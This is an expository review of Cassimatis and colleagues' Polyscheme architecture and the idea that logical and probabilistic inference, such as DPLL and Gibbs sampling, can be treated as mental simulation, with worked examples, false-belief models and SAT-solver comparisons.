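# Reasoning as mental simulation: Nick Cassimatis and colleagues on the Polyscheme architecture

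## Polyscheme and the search for a small set of capacities, 2002–2006

In cognitive science, mental simulation means supposing that something is true and letting the mind's usual mechanisms work out what would follow. In 2009, Nicholas Cassimatis, Arthi Murugesan and Perrin Bignoli argued that some of the most powerful known algorithms for logical and probabilistic inference amount to simulating alternate states of the world, and that the mechanisms of human perception could carry out the same operations. If so, people might reason with mechanisms they already had for seeing and tracking things.

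The argument grew out of an older, more ambitious project. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Polyscheme*, Cassimatis (2002) presented a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind in software within which researchers build models of particular abilities. Polyscheme was meant to let very different ways of representing and reasoning work together on one problem. The hope was that a fairly small number of capacities, properly combined, could be enough for human-level intelligence.

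### Too much knowledge and too many algorithms

By 2006 Cassimatis, who had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, was using the term "profusion problem" for what he thought stood in the way of human-level AI. Part of the problem is how much knowledge even a narrow program can need. A user of a program that answers questions about a football schedule, for example, may ask for the first Pittsburgh Steelers game after Thanksgiving, the World Series, the next full moon or a daughter's birthday. The program then needs facts about holidays, baseball, astronomy and the user's family, and it is hard to define its domain in a way that excludes them. Large hand-built stores of common-sense facts, such as Cyc, already existed, and Cassimatis thought them useful, but none held everything that such questions might require.

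There were also many different methods. A program that holds a spoken conversation has to turn sound into words, find the structure of the sentence, guess what the speaker wants and plan a reply. In the mid-2000s researchers handled each of these jobs with a different class of algorithm: hidden Markov models for the sound, chart- and search-based parsers for the grammar, and logical, case-based or probabilistic methods for the speaker's intentions. Psychologists had evidence that in people each of these processes constrains the others. So the algorithms ought to influence one another while they run, but their data structures give them no common way to do it. Putting each algorithm in a module that sends messages to the other modules does not help much, because each algorithm's inner steps remain inaccessible to the others. Cassimatis did not expect the machine learning of the time to solve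 this problem either.

His answer was the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that there is a relatively small set of computational problems such that, once a machine solves them as well as people do, it can be adapted relatively easily to the other problems that human-level intelligence involves. Cassimatis's preliminary list covered reasoning about time, space, parthood, categories, causation, uncertainty, belief and desire. He thought the hypothesis worth pursuing even if it held for most domains of thought rather than all, since it would still reduce most of the work.

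Cassimatis drew some of his evidence from evolution. The human brain reached its present form before there were airplanes, parliaments or equity markets, and evolution is too slow to have added new mechanisms for thinking about them. People must therefore think about a stock market by adapting mechanisms they already used to think about physical objects and one another. This is a good argument that the old mechanisms suffice, but a weaker one that they are few, because early humans may have needed many mechanisms to handle tools and rivals.

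Cassimatis drew on the work of the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who wrote the meanings of many verbs with a handful of primitives based on physical motion. "John entered the room" becomes GO(John, [path [to: room]]). The same formula, applied to other domains, covers John becoming drunk, a class extending to 9 pm, or $100 passing into John's possession. Cassimatis recognized that a shared notation does not by itself provide a shared way of reasoning. Roger Schank had proposed a modest set of primitives for the meanings of human language in the 1970s, and Cassimatis thought that Schank's program and Jackendoff's both fell short because nobody had built a human-level reasoner about the space and causation to which the primitives refer.

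The psychological evidence bears more directly on mechanism. D. C. Richardson and colleagues found that people consistently match the verb "push" with a picture of figures side by side and "respect" with a picture of one figure above another, perhaps because people look up to those they respect. In a later experiment, people found sentences with "vertical" verbs such as "respect" harder to understand while looking at objects arranged horizontally. Neuroscientists had also repeatedly found visual and motor regions of the brain active during thought that involved no perception. These findings make it likely that abstract thought engages visual machinery, but they leave open whether that machinery does the inferring, as the hypothesis requires, or only accompanies it.

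### How Polyscheme works

Even a short list of capacities raises the integration problem again on a smaller scale, since the best programs for reasoning about time work quite differently from the best programs for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Polyscheme preserves these differences by building a system from modules, called specialists, each with its own data structures and way of making inferences. One may be a neural network, another a set of rules, and another a store of remembered cases. Each specialist must be able to translate to and from a simple language of propositions that they all share.

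In a later technical report, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Attention Manipulations on Operator Performance in C2 Task*, Cassimatis writes a proposition as P(x, …, t, w), meaning that the relation P holds of the things x, … during the time interval t in the world w. A world is a complete history of states, past, present and future. R is the real world, and E, for "eternity", is the interval that contains all others. A proposition can be true, false or unknown. The last argument, w, makes simulation possible. To suppose that a door is open, the system considers Open(door, t, w) for some world w other than R, without having to alter its record of reality. A specialist that can draw conclusions about R can draw them about w by the same means.

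Polyscheme has a single focus of attention, so all its specialists work on the same proposition at the same time. In each cycle of a continuous loop, a focus manager selects a proposition, and each specialist gives its opinion on whether it is true. Each specialist then receives and stores the others' opinions and makes whatever inferences its own methods allow. Finally, each specialist can change the queue from which the manager selects the next proposition.

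Cassimatis illustrates the loop with a perception specialist that detects A and C, a rule specialist with the rule that A implies B, and a neural network that classifies any situation containing both B and C as D. When A comes into focus, the perception specialist asserts it, and the rule specialist infers B and puts B in the queue. When B comes into focus, the rule specialist asserts it and the network stores it. When C comes into focus, the network classifies the situation as D and puts D in the queue. The other specialists receive D only when it comes into focus. This two-step inference takes four turns of the loop, which Cassimatis admits is cumbersome, and fast specialists also have to wait for slow ones. In return, no specialist builds on a proposition that conflicts with another specialist's information, and a proposition that one specialist raises for one purpose may be useful to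 another specialist.

In 2006 Cassimatis gave his "current best guess" at the basic operations that every specialist performs. He called them common functions, and there were four:

- Forward inference: given a set of beliefs, infer others that follow from them.
- Subgoaling: to find out whether P is true, set out to determine propositions that would imply or falsify it.
- Simulating alternate worlds: represent possible, hypothetical or counterfactual states of the world and make inferences about them.
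- Identity matching: given some propositions about an object, find other objects that might be the same one.

Two principles justify so short a list. According to the common function principle, many AI algorithms are sequences of these same operations. Search, for instance: when uncertain about A, represent a world where A is true and infer forward, do the same for a world where A is false, and repeat if that leads to further uncertainty. Stochastic simulation, a family of methods for estimating probabilities, differs mainly in visiting the world where A is true more often when A is the likelier option. (DPLL, an algorithm for logical constraints, and Gibbs sampling, a probabilistic one, are developed versions of these two recipes.)

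The multiple implementation principle adds that many kinds of mechanism can carry out each operation. Forward inference happens in a neural network when activation spreads from the input units to the output units, in a rule system when a rule fires, and in a hierarchy of categories when a member of one category also counts as a member of every category above it. A single specialist can perform all four functions in its own way. A neural network that recognizes objects, for example, infers forward by computing an object's category from its features. It subgoals by returning the propositions that its input units represent, since knowing whether these are true would settle the category. It matches identities by returning every object it has previously put in the same category. It simulates a counterfactual world when its inputs are features that the object does not really have.

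Once every algorithm is expressed as a sequence of foci, two algorithms can be combined by interleaving their sequences. Cassimatis imagined a task with eleven foci, where six are used to fire rules, eight are used to update a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilistic dependencies), and three of these are used for both. An inference made partway through one process is immediately available to the other.

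Cassimatis acknowledged that these descriptions of algorithms are rough. "Suppose, infer, repeat" leaves out how a search program chooses what to suppose next, and much of a fast program's speed comes from that choice. In Polyscheme, the focus manager makes this choice. Cassimatis explained most of his examples with a plain queue, but thought his longer-term aims would almost certainly need something more sophisticated.

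### A robot that loses sight of its target

Cassimatis first applied Polyscheme to everyday physics. His thesis, *Polyscheme*, included a program, S6, that viewed a simple physical world through a two-dimensional projection. He reported that it reasoned successfully about many of the scenarios researchers use to study what infants and young children know about objects. S6 kept track of which object was which, inferred events it could not see, and revised its inferences when new information arrived. Cassimatis was already describing its methods as part of a "common sense substrate" that underlies much of human cognition.

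In 2004 Cassimatis and colleagues used Polyscheme to make a mobile robot follow a second robot around a room. As Cassimatis describes the case, the second robot disappears behind an obstacle, and a robot that looks exactly like it comes out on the other side. Polyscheme infers that they are the same robot and sends the tracking robot toward it. From its new position, the tracking robot sees another obstacle behind the first that would have blocked anything trying to pass. Polyscheme then infers that the robot that came out is not the one that disappeared.

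Three specialists did most of this work. A perception specialist detected the location and type of objects. A path specialist held a library of "path scripts", routes that robots typically take, and could propose a continuous path between the two sightings without searching through every possible one. A physical constraint specialist kept track of facts about objects, such as that solid ones do not pass through each other. If a script did not quite fit the situation, the constraint specialist detected the contradiction, and the system searched for changes to the script that would remove it. When the second obstacle came into view, the perception specialist requested immediate focus on it, and the other two updated their conclusions. The hidden path is a simulation in the sense of the 2009 argument because the system supposes events that nobody saw and uses its usual knowledge of objects to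 determine whether they could have happened.

The obvious alternative was to write the physical constraints as a satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a general-purpose solver looks for truth values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Cassimatis reports that the memory this needed grew exponentially with spatial resolution and exhausted a typical desktop computer at grids of around 5x5x5, or 125 cells. A bigger computer would not have helped much against exponential growth, though a better encoding might have. The comparison is evidence against giving the whole problem to one general method, but not against general methods as such. Polyscheme itself fell back on search whenever a script failed, and the scripts let that search start much closer to the answer.

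### A parser made from a physical reasoner

A system that reasons about hidden robots is still a system for physics. To support the substrate hypothesis, the same mechanisms have to work somewhere that looks nothing like physics, and Cassimatis (2004), in *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference*, chose syntax. His way in was to treat the utterance of a word as an event. It happens at a time, it belongs to a category, and it combines with other events into larger ones, much as a trigger-pull is part of firing a gun. On that view a good deal of grammar has a physical counterpart:

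| In a sentence | In the physical world |
|---|---|
| Word, phrase or sentence | Event |
| Word order | Order in time |
| A phrase within a larger phrase | A part of a larger event |
| What a phrase attaches to | Whether two events are the same event |
| What a pronoun refers to | Whether two objects are the same object |
| A phrase understood but not spoken in its place | An object that persists out of sight |

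The fourth row is the least obvious. Suppose an object falls off a shelf. One can infer that something must have pushed it, even without seeing the push. Later one notices claw marks on the shelf and infers that a cat walked there. If the cat walked close enough to where the object stood, the walking and the pushing may be the same event.

In "John saw the man with the telescope," the phrase "with the telescope" implies that it modifies some other part of the utterance, which Cassimatis calls pp-head. The hearer has to decide which of the spoken words pp-head is, and this is again a question of whether two events are identical. His candidates are Same("John", pp-head) and Same("the man", pp-head). Most grammarians would replace "John" with the verb "saw", since on that reading the telescope is the instrument of the seeing, but the treatment would be the same.

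To build the parser, Cassimatis stored knowledge of grammar in specialists that already existed for physics. He put word categories in the category specialist, word order in the temporal specialist, the grouping of words into phrases in the specialist for parts and wholes, and phrase structure rules in the physical constraint specialist. He gave Polyscheme sentences as lists of timed events. Given "The dog John bought bit him", Polyscheme infers from "dog" that a determiner should come before it, and then that this determiner is the "the" it has already received. It also infers that the unspoken object of "bought" is the same phrase as the subject of "bit". The parse is a complete set of such identities.

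Cassimatis also tried to derive a rule of grammar from a process used in physical reasoning. In "The doctor Mary met at Bill's house likes herself", the word "herself" can refer to the doctor but not to Mary. Linguists explain this with a condition on sentence structure, and some of them think such conditions are innate and specific to language. Polyscheme has a process called part inhibition, which reduces attention to the parts of an object once the whole has been identified, because the parts generally move with the object. Applied to the sentence, part inhibition suppresses "Mary" and "Bill's house" as parts of a longer noun phrase, leaving the doctor as the likeliest referent. The idea is ingenious but needs more work than the example suggests. As Cassimatis describes it, the process inhibits anything that is part of something larger, which would include the long noun phrase about the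 doctor, since that is part of the sentence. The example works because it applies inhibition only to noun phrases inside other noun phrases.

Cassimatis offered little evaluation. He illustrated one full parse and worked through the "herself" example, but reported no test on a body of text, no accuracy figure and no comparison with human readers. He wrote that "considerable work remains", including more languages, more constraints and an empirical check on part inhibition. In *A Model of Syntactic Parsing Based on Domain-General Cognitive Mechanisms*, Murugesan and Cassimatis (2006) acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown its correspondences to be enough for a sophisticated theory of grammar. They took one such theory, Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, and rewrote its main rules in terms of events. In this grammar, each word carries a bundle of features that includes what must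 come before and after it. A noun that requires a preceding determiner is represented as an event that requires a preceding event, just as opening a locked door requires first taking out the keys. The system accepts "the dog" but rejects "the go" because "go" requires a preceding noun phrase and "the" is a determiner. This paper also gave worked rules but no figures for coverage or accuracy.

Murugesan and Cassimatis left the use of world knowledge in parsing for future work, though interpreting their own telescope sentences depends on it. People who hear "I saw a star with a telescope" take the telescope to be the instrument, while people who hear "I saw an astronomer with a telescope" usually take it to be near the astronomer, because of what they know about stars and astronomers. A parser that shares its focus of attention with every other specialist should be able to use such knowledge,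 and this is probably the best practical reason to build one inside Polyscheme.

Cassimatis had a principled reason not to worry much about matching human data. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem* that models can fit reaction times and error rates very well without explaining how anything can be intelligent. The Wright brothers' airplane could not be used to predict how often birds flap their wings, but it showed that certain principles were enough for flight. This is a fair defense of a parser that nobody had compared with human readers, but a weaker defense of one that nobody had tried on many sentences. The airplane did fly, and the equivalent for a parser would be handling the sentences people ordinarily use.

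One mapping of this kind shows that a physical reasoner's vocabulary of events, parts, times and identities is rich enough to state a fair amount of grammar. That alone is not very surprising, since one can state the rules of almost any domain in a sufficiently general notation, and some of the 2006 rules do read like grammar rules under new names. The work bears on the hypothesis only where a mechanism built for objects also handles language without alteration. Resolving identities is the best example, and part inhibition would be another if it held up. The mapping also reduces only one side of the profusion problem, since Cassimatis needed no new algorithms for syntax but still had to supply the grammatical knowledge.

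According to the hypothesis, the rest of the work should be relatively easy once the substrate is in place. Cassimatis reported that the parser took "very little extra work" once he had found the correspondences between syntax and physics. But he found them himself, and a machine with human-level intelligence would have to find such correspondences on its own. He listed automating that step as the third part of his research program and expected existing work on analogy to provide much of the solution.

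## The 2009 argument: logical and probabilistic inference as simulation

If people reason by mental simulation, the origin of reasoning is easier to explain, because reasoning would be a further use of the mechanisms for perceiving and acting, which appeared earlier both in evolution and in childhood. But those mechanisms may not be powerful enough. It is easy to believe that people use them to picture a sofa going round the bend in a staircase, but harder to believe that they use them to find a contradiction among twenty conditions or weigh two explanations of the same evidence. Cassimatis, Murugesan and Bignoli addressed this doubt in their 2009 paper.

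The answer matters for the cognitive substrate hypothesis. *An architectural framework for complex cognition* lists the simulation of alternate worlds among the problems in the substrate, and the more that simulation can do, the shorter the rest of the list can be. The main rival view expects much less of perception. According to computationalism, as *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning* describes it, people reason by manipulating symbols according to rules, and in the classic version they do this in a central system separate from the senses. (Philosophers also use the name "simulation theory" for something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* covers the theory that people understand other minds by simulating them.)

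The 2009 argument has two premises. The first is that some of the strongest AI algorithms for logical and probabilistic inference can fairly be described as simulating alternate states of the world. The second is that certain mechanisms of human perception can perform the same operations, even if the brain implements them quite differently from a computer. It follows that the mechanisms of perception can explain at least as much of human reasoning as those algorithms can. Cassimatis, Murugesan and Bignoli acknowledged that this does not show simulation theory to be true. The argument answers the objection that simulation is too weak, but people might still reason in some other way.

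In his 2002 thesis, Cassimatis had already described backtracking search and stochastic simulation as ways of directing Polyscheme's attention. The 2009 paper added perception to this account.

### Proving something by supposing it false

Programmers can turn many problems in planning, diagnosis and circuit design into satisfiability (SAT) problems. They usually write each logical constraint as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here are three clauses about whether Pat (P), Quinn (Q) and Rosa (R) are at home:

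- P or Q
- P or not-Q or not-R
- P or R

The second clause is easier to read as the rule that if Quinn and Rosa are both at home, so is Pat. To find out whether the three clauses imply that Pat is at home, one could check all eight combinations of truth values for the three propositions.

The Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm, DPLL, makes a supposition and works out its consequences. If Pat is out, the first clause has only one alternative left, so Quinn is at home. For the same reason, the third clause implies that Rosa is at home. All three alternatives in the second clause are then false, so no world in which Pat is out can satisfy the constraints. If Pat is at home, all three clauses hold, whatever Quinn and Rosa are doing. DPLL has therefore simulated two worlds instead of checking eight assignments. The first world proves that Pat is at home, and the second shows that the constraints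 are consistent, which matters because any conclusion follows from inconsistent constraints.

If the third clause is dropped, it no longer follows that Pat is at home. With Pat out, Quinn must still be at home, and the second clause now forces Rosa to be out, which produces no contradiction.

In harder problems, the algorithm often draws every consequence it can without reaching a contradiction or a solution. DPLL then picks a proposition that is still unknown and supposes it true in a new world that inherits everything supposed so far. If that world fails, the algorithm tries the proposition as false. If both fail, an earlier supposition is wrong, and the algorithm goes back to change it, a step called backtracking. Much of the method's speed comes from drawing consequences early, because each truth value that follows from the others halves the number of assignments left to consider.

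In his technical report, Cassimatis wrote DPLL as a short sequence of Polyscheme's common functions. When a proposition remains unknown, the specialist that holds the constraints puts it and its negation at the front of the queue. Polyscheme therefore works out all it can from one supposition before returning to earlier items in the queue.

Modern variants of DPLL were among the fastest complete SAT algorithms in 2009, meaning that they could also establish that no solution exists. "Most powerful known" should be read as a description of 2009. In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms that take less than exponential time for 3-SAT, the version with three alternatives per clause. Anthropic published one of them in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026).

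### Estimating a probability by redrawing the world

Gibbs sampling does for probabilities roughly what DPLL does for logical constraints. Suppose the grass is wet one morning and we want to know how likely it is that it rained. The prior probability is 0.2 for rain and 0.3 for the sprinkler having run, and the two are independent. The probability that the grass is wet is 1 after both, 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone, and 0 after neither.

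With so few possibilities, one can work out the exact answer.

| What happened overnight | Prior probability | Chance of wet grass | Product | Probability given wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.159 |
| Rain only | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.333 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.508 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows with rain add up to 0.492. But the table doubles with every new yes-or-no variable, so with fifty variables it would have more than a quadrillion rows.

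Gibbs sampling visits one world at a time. It starts from any world that fits the evidence and redraws the uncertain variables one by one, each according to its probability given the current values of the others. In round i, the new value of variable xⱼ comes from the distribution

P(xⱼ | x₁⁽ⁱ⁾, …, xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾, xⱼ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, …, xₙ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾).

The variables before xⱼ already have their new values, and those after it still have their old ones. Over many rounds, the share of worlds in which a proposition is true approaches its probability given the evidence.

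For the wet grass, the algorithm needs only two calculations:

- Rain, if the sprinkler ran: 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.238.
- Sprinkler, if it rained: 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.323.

If either cause is absent, the other must be present, because something wet the grass. Suppose the first world has the sprinkler on and no rain. The algorithm redraws rain, which has a 0.238 chance of appearing, and it appears. The algorithm then redraws the sprinkler, which has a 0.323 chance of staying on, and it goes off. The new world has only rain. In the next round, the rain has to stay, and the sprinkler again has a 0.323 chance of being on. Over many rounds, the share of worlds with rain approaches 0.492.

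The estimate settles slowly because consecutive worlds resemble each other. The simulation must pass through a world with both sprinkler and rain to get from "sprinkler only" to "rain only". After 1,000 rounds the standard error is still about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nearly 8,000 rounds.

The Gibbs redraw for rain can fairly be called a comparison of simulated worlds, because it compares two versions of the night, one with rain and one without, by how well each accounts for the wet grass. It looks more like calculation, though, because it works back from the wet grass to its causes and involves a good deal of arithmetic. A more literal simulation would run each night forward, from the weather to the grass, and throw away the 62% of nights that leave the grass dry. It would arrive at the same 0.492.

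The two algorithms are related even when described without Polyscheme's vocabulary. In a thesis from the same year, Mansinghka (2009) introduced systematic stochastic search, a single recursive algorithm that extends a popular form of backtracking search to stochastic simulation.

### What perception would have to do

Cassimatis, Murugesan and Bignoli drew on three features of perception. Pattern completion fills in what the senses leave out, as when someone sees a whole cup although a book hides half of it. Negative priming is the tendency to respond more slowly to something one has just ignored. The third is a bias toward more likely options. Pattern completion serves as forward inference, and the other two are heuristics for dealing with conflicting options.

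Pattern completion is the most convincing of the three. Barsalou (2015), whose theory bases concepts on perception, also treats it as a kind of inference that concepts contribute to perceiving. Inferring "Quinn is at home" from "Pat is out" means filling in the rest of a scene from a part of it. But the 2009 paper used the term broadly, allowing that even a system of if-then rules might belong to a pattern completion mechanism. That makes the premise easier to accept, but it also makes simulation theory less distinct from the rival view that people reason with rules.

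The filling-in also has to work on imagined scenes. The neuroscientist Hesslow proposes a general theory of thinking as simulated interaction with the environment. One of its core assumptions is that imagining perceiving something is essentially the same as perceiving it, except that the brain generates the activity itself. Another is that one piece of perceptual activity can set off the next through association. If Hesslow is right, imagining a house without Pat could set off the image of Quinn in the same way as seeing one.

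DPLL also has to detect when a world contains a contradiction. In the example with Pat, one part of an imagined scene conflicts with another, so the mind would need some way to check a simulation against itself. Barsalou's account of truth might help, but it describes checking a simulation against what one perceives. As *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* summarizes it, the sentence "there is a dog on the table" triggers a simulation of seeing the dog, and one experiences truth when the simulation matches what is on the table.

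The bias toward likelier options has to be exactly the right strength. If a perceptual system that always settles on the likelier option starts with the sprinkler only, it never adds rain, because 0.238 is less than a half, and it concludes that rain is impossible. If it starts with rain only, it never turns on the sprinkler and concludes that rain is certain. To get 0.492, the system has to choose each option as often as its probability warrants. Icard (2014) defends the view that human inference works by this kind of probabilistic sampling, and finds it supported by behavioral data and apparently plausible for neurons. Negative priming is also not enough for a complete search. Suppressing an option the system has just set aside would steer it toward the alternative, much as DPLL turns from "Pat is out" to "Pat is at home". But a complete search has to rule out a failed world permanently,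 and negative priming only slows a response down.

The argument may also prove too much. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper can perform every operation in DPLL, but nobody would conclude that clerical work explains human reasoning. The second premise is interesting only if perception ordinarily performs these operations, without extra machinery to put them in order. That seems right for pattern completion, but it is much less clear for the control of a long search.

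### Is "world" only a new name for a truth assignment?

A skeptic could say that DPLL has always worked by assigning truth values and that calling a partial assignment a "world" explains nothing. Philosophers who study how people understand one another had raised a similar complaint. *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* objected that advocates had used "simulation" for processes too diverse for the term to be of much use. Heal (1994) recalled that D. H. Mellor would not concede any important difference between simulating another mind and having a theory of it.

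The skeptic is right about an ordinary SAT solver. Polyscheme officially defines a world as a complete history of states, but the world where Pat is at home leaves open where Quinn and Rosa are, so it covers four complete assignments. It records what the system knows under a supposition. *Worlds and the contingency descriptor* (1979), a note on an early knowledge representation language, had already warned that discussions of AI languages confused "domain worlds", which get their identity from the subject matter, with "knowledge worlds".

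Whether the new name adds anything depends on what "simulation" means. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, use the word for the step-by-step calculation of a physical system's complete trajectory. Pat's house has no trajectory, so DPLL is not simulation in this sense. *Affordance embeddings for situated language understanding* includes a much broader sense, setting a model's variables and running it to see the consequences, which DPLL easily meets. The most useful definition for this argument is running a process outside the context that normally triggers it. It comes from *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers from several disciplines, where it had 100% endorsement.

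On that definition, a process can be used to simulate only if it also has a normal use. The inference step in a SAT solver has no other use. Polyscheme's specialists do, because in Cassimatis's design the same mechanisms make inferences about the real world and hypothetical ones. A neural network that had learned the household's habits by watching it could infer "Quinn is at home" from "Pat is out" without a written clause, while the focus of attention still followed the order of DPLL. The technical report makes the same point about Gibbs sampling, where a neural network could do all the computing and Polyscheme would only choose what it computes next. This is the best reply to the skeptic. Scally (2014), in *Worlds as a unifying element of knowledge representation*, later used worlds to represent other people's beliefs and past and future versions of oneself, so the notion also has uses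 outside SAT.

The kind of simulation also affects the logic. Suppose a program works out who is at home, and one of its lines puts Pat at home whenever Quinn and Rosa are both there. If we intervene by overriding that line and keeping Pat out, the program finishes with Quinn and Rosa at home and Pat out, without a contradiction. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, analyzed conditional statements as interventions on simulation programs and found that some basic logical principles, common to all the existing approaches, no longer held. So a mind that can simulate can't necessarily carry out DPLL. It also needs a way of supposing things that leaves every constraint in force, including those that count against the supposition.

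### Backtracking, learned clauses and thousands of samples

Even if perception can perform each operation, it may not be able to keep track of a long series of them. How serious this is depends on the algorithm.

Gibbs sampling needs almost no memory because it stores only the current world and a running count of the worlds in which it rained. But drawing thousands of samples takes time, and people may stop early. *Stochastic hypothesis generation and mental simulation* models human statistical inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Gibbs sampling. When the model takes only a limited number of samples, it reproduces several biases in people's judgments of probability. This makes sampling a more believable account of how people reason, but a mind that stops early also benefits much less from the algorithm than a computer does.

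Some methods of logical search are just as undemanding. WalkSAT, which Cassimatis also wrote in terms of common functions, starts with random truth values and flips them one at a time. It usually flips the proposition that will make the most clauses true, but occasionally flips one at random. If it starts with only Quinn at home, the clause "P or R" is false, and flipping P makes all three clauses true. WalkSAT considers only one world at a time and never backtracks. It can find a world that satisfies every clause but can never prove that none exists, so it could not have shown that Pat must be at home.

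For proofs, DPLL has to remember each current supposition and whether it has tried the alternative. That is at most one entry per proposition, which a computer can easily store. But people can keep track of only a handful of moving objects at once, and a problem with hundreds of propositions might need dozens of suppositions at once.

The fast solvers of 2009 stored more than that. After a contradiction, they identified the suppositions that had jointly caused it and added a clause ruling out that combination, so that the search would not repeat it elsewhere. A solver can accumulate many thousands of these learned clauses. DPLL is still complete without them, but it is much slower on many practical problems, and the claim to match the most powerful algorithms depends on them.

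Long-term memory could do some of this work. Polyscheme can include a specialist that remembers earlier situations. When one resembles the present problem, the specialist in effect flips several truth values at once, and WalkSAT then repairs whatever does not fit. Bignoli, Cassimatis and Murugesan (2010), in *Efficient Constraint-Satisfaction in Domains with Time*, reported that memory retrieval, together with the ability to introduce new objects during inference, clearly improved on pure SAT algorithms. The cognitive substrate hypothesis allows for such a memory, but reasoning would then depend on memory as well as perception.

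DPLL embeds one supposed world inside another whenever a single supposition does not settle the problem. Such embedding is harder to find in perception. In a footnote to a follow-up paper, *Perceptual simulations can be as expressive as first-order logic*, Uchida, Cassimatis and Scally (2012) left open how embedded simulations relate to perceptual mechanisms, and said only that they believed some perceptual illusions involve a similar chain.

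## Tests and extensions, 2007–2014: speed, beliefs and first-order logic

Polyscheme can also use a supposed world to represent what another person believes. Psychologists test this ability in children with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the task's story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate on the kitchen counter and goes out to play, and his mother then moves it to a cabinet. When asked where Maxi will look, three-year-olds usually say the cabinet, where the chocolate is, while four-year-olds usually say the counter, where he left it.

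### Seeing the world as Sue

Many developmental psychologists think that children pass the test once they acquire a concept of belief, as part of a growing theory of how minds work. Simulation theorists think that children get better at imagining themselves in Maxi's place. In *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis pointed out that a child who imagines being Maxi still knows that the chocolate is in the cabinet, so simulation theorists also need to explain what keeps that knowledge out of the simulation.

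Their 2007 model uses a version of the task with a cookie, two jars and an agent named Sue. When Polyscheme recognizes Sue as an agent, it creates a world w in which Same(self, Sue, E, w) is true, so that in w Polyscheme is Sue. Facts from the real world carry over into w with slightly less certainty, which lets Polyscheme override them. The model then goes through these steps:

1. Polyscheme and Sue both see the cookie in jar A, so the cookie is in jar A in w too.
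2. Sue goes outside. Polyscheme stays, and sees the cookie move to jar B.
3. Since Polyscheme is Sue in w, its own line of sight puts the cookie in jar B there as well. If it stops at this point, it gives the three-year-old's answer.
4. A specialist detects that Polyscheme's line of sight differs from Sue's. Polyscheme turns its attention to Sue's and infers again that the cookie is in jar A, because objects usually stay where they were.

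The model uses the same five rules for both ages. Under these rules, for example, people know where an object is if they see it, and they reach for an object they want where they know it to be. The fourth step differs between the ages, and Polyscheme has to learn the change. Whenever it predicts an action, it keeps track of which propositions are true, and after enough wrong predictions about Sue it associates lines of sight with error. From then on, when two lines of sight conflict, it attends to the other person's.

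The relation Same had already been used for the hidden robot and for pronouns, so this is a good example of reusing an old mechanism in a new domain. But Bello and colleagues had to add three mechanisms to the substrate. One tracks lines of sight, another detects human agents, and the third makes exceptions to the principle that identical things share all their properties. (Without exceptions, Sue would have to be both indoors and outdoors.) They argued that all three have uses outside social reasoning. That is plausible, but adding a few mechanisms for every new domain would eventually produce a long list.

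They compared the model only with the general shift between the ages of three and four, and did not fit the proportion of children who pass at each age or say how many wrong predictions the model needed before it changed its answer. They suspected that children pass late because children seldom need to compare their own line of sight with somebody else's. They acknowledged that infants who look at things together with an adult may already get such practice, and suggested that the task is harder because it also requires predicting an action.

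An earlier Polyscheme model produced the same shift in a different way. Bello and Cassimatis (2006), in *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition*, used a relation called MindOf to link a person to a world, and gave their simulated four-year-old a rule that people search where the object is in that world. Their three-year-old lacked this rule and did not use worlds for other minds. In the 2007 model, the younger child has all the necessary knowledge but attends to the wrong thing. Both models produce the shift, so the shift alone can't show which is right. Bello and colleagues cited studies in which young children already understand that what people see affects what they know. They used this evidence against a rival Bayesian model, but it also favors their 2007 model over the 2006 one. A direct test would be to give three-year-olds extra practice with differing lines of sight,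 which should help them if the 2007 model is right.

The 2006 model explained why children can pass a similar test at a younger age. In an experiment by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, Susan has seen a marker on the kitchen table but not the one on the living-room shelf, and children must predict where she will look for a marker. Bello and Cassimatis showed that the single rule that people look for things where they have seen them is enough. Nothing moved while Susan was away, so the child can answer without representing her view of the world separately.

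### Racing against SAT solvers

The cookie problem involves only a few propositions. To test Polyscheme on larger problems, Cassimatis and his group compared it with leading satisfiability solvers, first on planning a path among moving obstacles.

Such problems become large when they involve time. An ordinary SAT solver needs a separate variable for every fact at every moment, such as "door 17 is open at time 1" and "door 17 is open at time 2". Using intervals instead doesn't solve this, because 100 moments give 4,950 possible intervals. The solver would also have to consider a robot leaving at moment 1, at moment 2 and so on, even when the exact moment makes no difference.

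GenDPLL, a version of DPLL in Polyscheme, treats times as indefinite. It can suppose that a robot moves from A to B at some time t and work out the limits on t only if they become relevant. A rule matcher draws the consequences of each supposition. One of its rules is that an object that moves to a place not next to where it started must have been somewhere adjacent in between.

In the test, each program had to find the shortest path between two endpoints on a two-dimensional grid with obstacles that changed position. One rival, LazySAT, searches by changing one truth value at a time and creates constraints only as needed. The other, MiniMaxSAT, searches systematically and builds on MiniSAT, which won the 2006 SAT Competition. Cassimatis reports that GenDPLL's CPU time, averaged over 10 runs for each number of time points, stayed roughly constant as that number grew. GenDPLL was faster than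 LazySAT beyond about 5 time points and faster than MiniMaxSAT beyond about 35. If anything, the comparison favored LazySAT, because its timing stopped once it found any path that broke no hard constraint, even if the path was not the shortest.

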